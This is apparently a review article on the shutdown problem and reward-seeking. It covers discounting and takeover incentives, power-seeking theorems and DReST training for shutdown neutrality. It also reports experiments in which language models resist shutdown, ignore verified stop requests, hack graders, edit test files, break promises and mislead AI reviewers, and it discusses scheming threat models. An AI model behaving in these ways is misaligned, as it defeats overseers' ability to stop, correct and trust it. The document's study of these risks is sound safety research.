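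Their argument concerns an advanced agent that aims to maximise a reward people may at some point withhold. Such an agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control if it gets the chance. Suppose it can either cooperate, earning 1 per step for 100 steps until people stop the reward, or spend 50 steps without reward on an attempt to take control. If the attempt succeeds, it earns 1 per step forever, and if it fails, it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, cooperating has a discounted return of about 10, and even a certain takeover has a return of only about 0.05. With γ = 0.999, cooperating returns about 95 and a successful takeover about 951, so the attempt has the higher expected return if its chance of success is above about 10%.

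Cohen and colleagues do not expect tests to solve this problem. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers may have to give it a real opportunity to escape. A capable agent could recognise a clearly artificial test and behave well until it gets a real opportunity. They therefore want the restrictions to apply before anyone builds such an agent.

Cohen presented the proposal at Oxford in December 2024, at an event listed as *'Regulating advanced AI systems' with Michael Cohen* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2024). Developers have meanwhile continued to train agents for longer tasks, including the coding agents with up to 100 turns described earlier. It is not obvious which of these agents would count as sufficiently capable, or how a regulator would measure how far ahead they plan. As OpenAI Five showed, an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to this. *Position*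 (2025), a paper from IBM Research, suggests judging agents instead by how long a sequence of actions they carry out on their own. A regulator could observe this more directly than an agent's planning horizon, but a rule based on it might also cover simple agents that run for a long time without planning far ahead.

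## Agents trained not to care how long they run

Cohen and colleagues propose the ban because they worry that a far-sighted agent would try to escape human control. The simplest way to control an agent is to switch it off. An agent that earns rewards only while it runs would then lose all its later rewards, and the discount factor γ determines how much it would give up to prevent this. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, and someone is about to shut it down after the current step. Staying on forever would earn it a further γ / (1 − γ), which is 1 less than its effective horizon. To maximise its return, it should give up any amount of reward below 9 to stay on if γ = 0.9, below 99 if γ = 0.99, and below 999 if γ = 0.999.

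In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that patience makes this harder, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. A low γ would reduce this incentive but would also make the agent neglect long projects. Thornley instead proposes letting the agent be as patient as its work requires and training it not to care how long it runs.

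### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is. They considered every way of distributing a set of rewards over the states of an environment. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. If the agent maximises its average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, it goes to the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in a tenth of the arrangements, so the agent stays on in the other nine tenths.

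The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. A living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the game's score. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the states it can reach in one step, so later options don't affect its choice.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies also tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, which goes well beyond avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the argument would imply the disempowerment of humanity only if agents regarded that as necessary for preventing shutdown.

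### Finding the threshold for γ

Developers do not choose rewards at random, and a trained agent may pursue something other than its training reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only "training-compatible" goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function, and they call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

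Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, from which it can reach only states that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down and earns the reward of the shutdown state once. Other actions lead to states that the agent can visit repeatedly. No reward is negative. Because training included none of these states, swapping their rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another.

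Let T be the reward of the shutdown state and R the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with a visit at step t counting γ to the power t − 1. Leaving out a factor of γ that applies to both options, shutdown earns T and the repeated visits earn at least RV. The proof has two steps:

- If shutdown is optimal, T is at least RV. If V is greater than 1, T must therefore be greater than R.
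- After the swap, shutdown earns R and the visits earn at least TV. Since V is greater than 1 and T is greater than R, shutdown is no longer optimal.

Suppose a robot can shut down now or go to a charging station, which it reaches at step 11 and can revisit every 10 steps. All other states give no reward. Then

V = γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰),

which is greater than 1 if γ¹⁰ is greater than 1/2. The threshold is γ = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, which gives an effective horizon of 15 steps. The table shows the robot's choice if the shutdown state is worth 8 and the station 5, and its choice after a swap.

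| γ | V | Station or shutdown, original rewards | Station or shutdown, swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.7 or 8: shut down | 4.3 or 5: shut down |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 7.5 or 8: shut down | 11.9 or 5: stay on |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 47 or 8: stay on | 76 or 5: stay on |

With these rewards, the swap already makes staying on better at γ = 0.91. When γ is above 0.933, the swap makes staying on better for any pair of rewards that originally made shutdown better.

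If n states have a V greater than 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour staying on. At least n / (n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour staying on, which is half for one such state, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. Raising γ adds states to the count. For example, a station that the robot reaches at step 101 and revisits every 100 steps counts only if γ is above about 0.993.

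To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal, which they describe as a simplification. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this implausible and gives the example of an agent that finds an unattended albino snake. If the agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, it will probably not steal this snake either, even though the situation is new. But under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than its counterpart that favours theft, and each additional option, such as killing the snake, makes walking away less likely.

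CoinRun supports part of each position. The agent learned the wrong goal, as Krakovna and Kramar's argument allows, but that goal was closely related to its training rather than an arbitrary preference among unfamiliar states. An agent's response to a new shutdown request may therefore depend on whether its training included anything similar. The theorem doesn't address this because it treats all unvisited states alike.

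### A theorem about the shutdown button

Thornley's theorem does not require a random choice of goals. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad sets out six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
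- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when it acts.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get by staying on will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. An agent that prefers what it expects to get after shutdown will try to cause the button to be pressed, like the agents with negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the probability of shutdown is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent shutdown, and 90% if it tries to cause it. If staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, these options have expected values of 6, 9.2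 and 2.8. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3.2 in expected value to prevent shutdown.

Thorstad accepts the proof but argues that it leaves out what the agent can learn from a request to shut down. Suppose an agent believes that carrying on is worth 10, except for a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. The expected value of carrying on is 4.9, which is better than the 0 it gets from shutting down. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, the expected value falls to −15.5, and the agent should shut down. The agent might also care about respecting people's wishes, in which case disobeying a request would be worse for it than tampering with a button when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

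Both replies assume that the agent cares about disasters or about what people want. Thornley argues that developers would find it hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to train them specifically not to tamper with shutdown buttons. Thorstad thinks an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop when they warn it of a catastrophe. The theorem therefore doesn't show how likely dangerous resistance is, but it does show why a badly misaligned agent could be hard to shut down. Thornley's proposed training method is meant for that case.

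### Preferences only between runs of the same length

According to Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, theorems of this kind also assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it were indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding a single coin to the long run would make it prefer the long run.

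Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences that satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but it has no preference between either short run and a long run with three. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them.

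An agent in the real world rarely knows exactly how long it will run, so it has to choose between gambles. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose two options, X and Y, could each lead to the same set of run lengths. If u(X given l) is the value of X when the run has length l, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

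Σ u(X given l) > Σ u(Y given l),

where both sums cover all the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

For example, suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run with 2 coins or a long run with 10, and can spend one coin to reduce the chance of the short run to 10%. An agent that maximises the expected number of coins would spend it, because this raises the expected number from 6 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. A neutral agent ignores the change in probabilities, so it compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 1 + 9 = 10 and keeps its coin.

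Thornley and colleagues also give an informal reason why POST should lead to such behaviour. An agent that chooses randomly between run lengths when the choice is free, but gives something up to influence them at other times, is like someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the toss. They expect training to remove this wasteful behaviour from capable agents, though they call their argument somewhat speculative.

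### A reward that discourages repetition

To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment, and a run length earns less if the agent has already chosen it often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and k is the number of available lengths. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run count equally.

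If the agent had chosen all lengths equally often, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times before run i. The exponent is therefore positive for a length the agent has chosen more often than that and negative for one it has chosen less often. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four runs. In the fifth run, choosing the long one again multiplies the reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23.

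An agent that remembered its choices could alternate between run lengths. The designers prevent this by making every run look the same to the agent and giving it no memory of earlier ones, so it can vary its run length only by choosing at random. In a series of two runs, an agent that always picks the same length and collects all the reward it can will earn about 1.95 in total, while one that picks each length half the time will earn 2.00 on average.

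DReST's discount applies to repetition and is separate from the ordinary discount factor γ, which still discounts delayed rewards within a run. The designer can set γ as high as the task requires.

Thornley and colleagues use two measures of success. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, where P(l) is the probability of a run of length l:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

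Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

Any policy that maximizes expected DReST return over a series of at least two runs provably also maximizes both measures.

### From one gridworld to many

In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent moved onto a button that added four more. The best coin it could reach in a short run was worth 2, and the best in a long run was worth 3. Agents trained on ordinary rewards almost always pressed the button and took the 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin they could reach either way. They took about as long to learn to collect coins as the ordinary agents did.

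DReST requires an estimate of m, which would be hard to calculate for a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues tested training without it. When one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5. This suggests the estimate can be quite rough, although an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose one length 89% of the time.

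These agents learned each gridworld separately and used no neural networks. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| Training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
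| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents scored higher on usefulness in the training gridworlds, but the DReST agents scored higher in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduces overfitting. But usefulness measures only how well an agent does for the run length it chose, so the table doesn't show that the DReST agents collected more coins in total.

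### Language models that may pay to stay on

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about similar gridworlds. A version trained on ordinary rewards always chose the long run with the better coin on 1,000 test questions. In one breakdown of the DReST version's answers, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never a worse option.

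In a separate test, the models could choose to influence a human overseer. Doing so increased the expected reward but reduced oversight and earned less for any given run length. The ordinary model chose it 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. A neutral agent should never choose it, and a model that had merely learned to answer at random would also choose it about 50% of the time.

A later version of the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, provides stronger evidence. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on choices between runs with known lengths, then tested them on a kind of choice that did not occur in training. The models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each run length, which raised the expected score.

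| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Greater randomness cannot explain these results, since it would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. But only Qwen clearly showed the intended pattern in the control tests. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for each run length, and was nearly indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when a neutral agent would have favoured doing so. It may have learned a general aversion to affecting shutdown instead of the intended rule.

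Both models also kept a substantial probability of paying, and they answered only short questions. The researchers plan to test DReST on agents that use computers, including on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

### What neutrality costs

Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An agent that maximises coins always chooses the long run and gets 2, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and gets 1.5 on average. If the long run yields 100 coins, the maximiser gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Both agents have a usefulness of 1 in either case, because each collects every coin available in the run it chose.

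Thorstad considers this a large loss of performance to accept for safety. A longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it, and a neutral agent ignores this advantage. Thorstad compares it to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise makes the best of each run length without considering that it could bring about a longer run.

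Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that maximised the total number of coins would have to prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown. They therefore consider part of the loss intended.

Their other reply is that run lengths are uncertain in the real world, so a neutral agent would act like someone who is sure that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person can still work hard and make long-term plans, and the agent would likewise not choose between long and short projects at random. This reply only partly answers the coin example, because an agent can sometimes affect how long it runs. For instance, if a breakdown counts as shutdown, a neutral agent will not give up any coins to make a breakdown less likely. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much useful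 work neutral agents do overall.

An agent whose other goals had gone wrong might not stay neutral about how long it runs. Reliably training an agent to be neutral might also be as hard as training it to have the right goals. Proponents expect it to be easier, because the rule is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. They have not yet compared neutrality with other rules in unfamiliar situations.

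A neutral agent might also create other agents that are not neutral. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent this. It argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide its attempts just to avoid an earlier shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

Other proposals try to avoid the drawback of neutrality. A designer could adjust the agent's rewards so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much as staying on, or make the agent treat a shutdown request as evidence about its own goal. Thornley and colleagues object that many such ideas are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on simple agents. Researchers have tested one such idea, which is to use learning algorithms that interruptions do not bias. In a gridworld test that Thornley and colleagues describe, an agent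 trained with the Rainbow algorithm allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it.

### Do current language models resist shutdown?

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

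The original instructions did not ask the models to accept shutdown. When the researchers added such a request, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took precedence over the task reduced its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Results varied with the set-up, and Schlatter and colleagues report rates of up to 97% for some models despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. An earlier report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it.

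According to ScienceAlert, the researchers think the models were probably trying to finish their task, not to survive. A short horizon would not prevent this kind of resistance. If an agent is three steps from a reward of 1 for finishing, carrying on is worth 0.73 even with γ = 0.9, while stopping is worth 0.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. They told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request problems until the shutdown happened. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which would have given a model that valued its own survival more reason to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their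 instructions would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

Thorstad adds that none of the models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment could have caused serious harm by continuing, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a model would respond if it had to be stopped to prevent a catastrophe.

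Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models in a wider range of situations. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of computer tasks and asked each model to continue. They used six kinds of request, including a plain instruction to stop and a warning that the task had nearly exhausted its budget. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

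Some models continued even after confirming the signature. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply followed a successful check. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In another test, it treated the budget warning as a reason to work faster. On SWE-bench Verified, failures became more common later in the recordings, rising from 0.3% to 1.2%, which fits the idea that models avoid abandoning nearly finished work. But on Terminal-Bench, the rate was highest around the middle, and the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious.

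In the benchmark tasks, most models that failed to comply just issued the next command, and few openly refused. A developer who looked only for explicit refusals or requests for delay would have missed most of the failures.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a way to check signatures. In another experiment, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The correct response was to carry on with the task. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

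| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

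Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests but also failed to stop for 23% of the genuine ones. When it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench, so its earlier failures probably came from uncertainty about who sent the requests. Qwen 3.8 27B also improved, but it still failed to stop in more than a tenth of the tests, and it rarely used the signature check in responses that flagged a request as suspicious.

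## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints and what a model learns to want

When OpenAI's model o3 kept solving maths problems despite a shutdown warning, it may have wanted to finish the task or get a high score, or it may have followed a habit. Its behaviour could not show which, because training reinforces all three equally as long as they lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions when the action that earns the most reward is not the one the developer intended.

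Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model could come to want working programs, passed tests or the grader's approval. If the tests are good, it writes the same program in each case. But if one test contains a mistake, a model that wants working programs will point it out, one that wants passed tests will reproduce it in its program, and one that wants approval will do whichever it expects the grader to prefer.

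### Does training make a model want its reward?

Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking described in the previous section, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it usually does not. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

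The argument starts from how the training algorithms work. In REINFORCE, which Krueger and colleagues used in their tests of short-sighted training, each update changes the network's adjustable numbers θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. The learning rate α and the return G determine how far θ moves. The network does not receive G as an input. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and heading for the nearest bin, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

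Turner adds that a capable agent might avoid becoming a reward optimizer. Suppose the robot already wants the rubbish put away and finds a button that gives it reward directly. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing until it no longer cared about rubbish. That would be bad for its present goal, so it has a reason not to press it.

Turner's argument covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. It does not apply to AIXI, which chooses actions by predicting their rewards. Critics reply that the distinction is not sharp, because a network trained with PPO may learn to predict what earns reward and plan accordingly. Whether it does so probably depends on what it already knows. OpenAI's racing boat could learn to circle without any concept of points, but a language model has read about graders and benchmarks before its training with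 rewards begins. If thinking about the grader leads it to a higher-scoring answer, the update strengthens that thinking too. The argument therefore shows that a model won't automatically learn to want reward, though it still could.

### Why the training discount does not fix the learned one

The discount factor γ also affects the network only through G. It changes which actions training reinforces and how strongly, but many different time preferences could produce those actions.

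Suppose a designer trains an agent with γ = 0.99, and every choice in training is between a reward now and one three times as large 10 steps later. The optimal policy is to wait, because the later reward is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as much as the immediate one. But an agent that had learned any discount factor above about 0.896 would also wait every time and earn the same rewards in training.

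Suppose the delay grows to 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is still worth 1.1 times as much as the immediate one, so waiting is still better. An agent that had learned a discount factor of 0.95 would take the immediate reward, because the later one would be worth only 0.02 times as much to it. An agent that had learned to pick the larger reward would have done equally well in training, but it would wait however long the delay was.

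Language models also learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning, and may pick up time preferences from it. A developer who wants to know how patient a model is therefore has to measure this, for instance by offering the model choices between sooner and later outcomes.

### Goals that outlast the episode

A model's time preference matters most for safety when it extends past the end of the episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines an episode as the period over which training pressures the model to optimise, which may be longer than what the developer calls an episode. For example, Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, but selection between learners still favoured those that gave up reward at one step for more at the next.

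Carlsmith distinguishes several kinds of model that could all perform well in training:

| Carlsmith's term | What the model pursues | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | The goal that the reward specifies | Pursuing the goal earns reward |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something that accompanied the goal, like the end of the level in CoinRun | In training, the two go together |
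| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward until the end of the episode | A high score is its aim |
| Schemer | Power later, for itself or other AI systems | A high score helps it get there |

A model that cares only about reward on the episode has no reason to give up any of that reward for influence afterwards. It may also be easier for testers to expose. If they credibly offer it reward for revealing a forbidden ability, it should do so, whereas a schemer has to consider what the testers will do with the result. But Carlsmith warns that such a model could still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, if this would earn it reward before the episode ended. This is more likely if the episode is very long.

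As with MONA, a model might acquire long-term goals that its training never rewarded. This could happen because training never gives the model a reason to limit its goals in time. For example, a model that learns to want reliable software may also want it to be reliable next year, because caring about next year does not lower its score today. It could also happen after the model comes to understand how its training works, if training then pushes it towards a long-term goal. A model with such a goal would have a reason to score well in every episode, because poor scores might lead developers to change the goal or withdraw the model. Carlsmith questions whether training could turn an ordinary model into a schemer this way, because training makes small changes and each one would have to improve the score.

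Training also discourages scheming in some ways. Until a model understands that it is in training, it loses reward whenever it sacrifices performance now for a later goal. Developers can add to this pressure by giving it tempting opportunities to do so. A schemer must also spend effort working out when to cooperate and when to act on its own goal, which may lower its performance.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than people, on varied, long tasks, and the model understands its situation. This personal estimate rests partly on how many different long-term goals would motivate a model to score well. Like Krakovna and Kramar's count of goals that favour staying switched on, the number of such goals is little help in predicting which goal a model will learn unless we also know how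 strongly training favours some goals over others. Carlsmith also makes this point, and suggests training on shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk.

A report from OpenAI, *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, shows that a model can at least reason about what happens after an episode ends. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes considered how its actions might affect the behaviour of future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked developers to exclude its output from training or give it a negative reward. These examples look more like caution than an attempt to gain power, but a scheming model would need the same understanding of how training changes a model.

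### How language models cheat their graders

Reward hacking is common in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to obtain information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. A user also asked a late training version of o3 for an odd number, while a block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and tried to satisfy the grader instead.

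Models also make their work look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups falsely convinced AI reviewers that the systems had accomplished something. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

None of this proves that a model wants reward, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program may have learned only that this trick makes tests pass. Højmark and colleagues therefore distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker would switch to something else if it learned that the grader no longer rewarded the trick, while a model that had learned only the trick would keep using it.

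A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of reward-seeking, but that evidence is incomplete. In the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied, 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests aimed at reward-seeking contained reasoning about graders, while 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. They also cite Anthropic's findings about reasoning that models do not write down. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

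### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, looked for reward-seeking without relying on a model's own account by changing what models believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

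Each copy learned from roughly 9,200 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described only what each authority preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models could not imitate an example. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws about programming style. Most of the experiments used harmless points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

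The researchers gave the grader and the users conflicting preferences because of a problem in their early experiments. A model taught only that the grader liked double quotation marks might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. If the model believes that users want single quotation marks, a desire to please them can't explain a switch to double.

They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. This may not be a fault of the method, because the original model, gpt-oss-120b, already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well.

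### What the o3 checkpoints did

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferred style more strongly than earlier ones, whichever authority's preference conflicted with the grader's. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the effect of swapping their preferences changed comparatively little between checkpoints.

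This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing the documents, because they should then also have responded more strongly to users, leadership and the law. The increase was large for short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but smaller or uncertain for longer programming exercises and coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

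The researchers then used the promise task to study honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

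| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the rate has little room to move. For the style experiments, Højmark and colleagues therefore compared odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). By the same calculation, swapping the beliefs here multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

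The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a task where it would face negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one transcript from the promise task, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway.

Another experiment used models that had already learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems, rewarding them only for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far swapping the beliefs shifted each model's style towards the grader's preference.

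| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention editing test files, and choosing between two ways of writing a loop has nothing to do with cheating. So gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a general tendency to satisfy the grader as well as a particular trick. The weaker result for Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood Research's impression that it had learned less from the training, although documents about OpenAI's grader may also have been less relevant to a model from another company.

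### How far the o3 results go

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before fine-tuning, so that figure does not mean the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader. Comparing the copies accounts for any effect common to both, but fine-tuning might also have changed them in ways the researchers did not look for.

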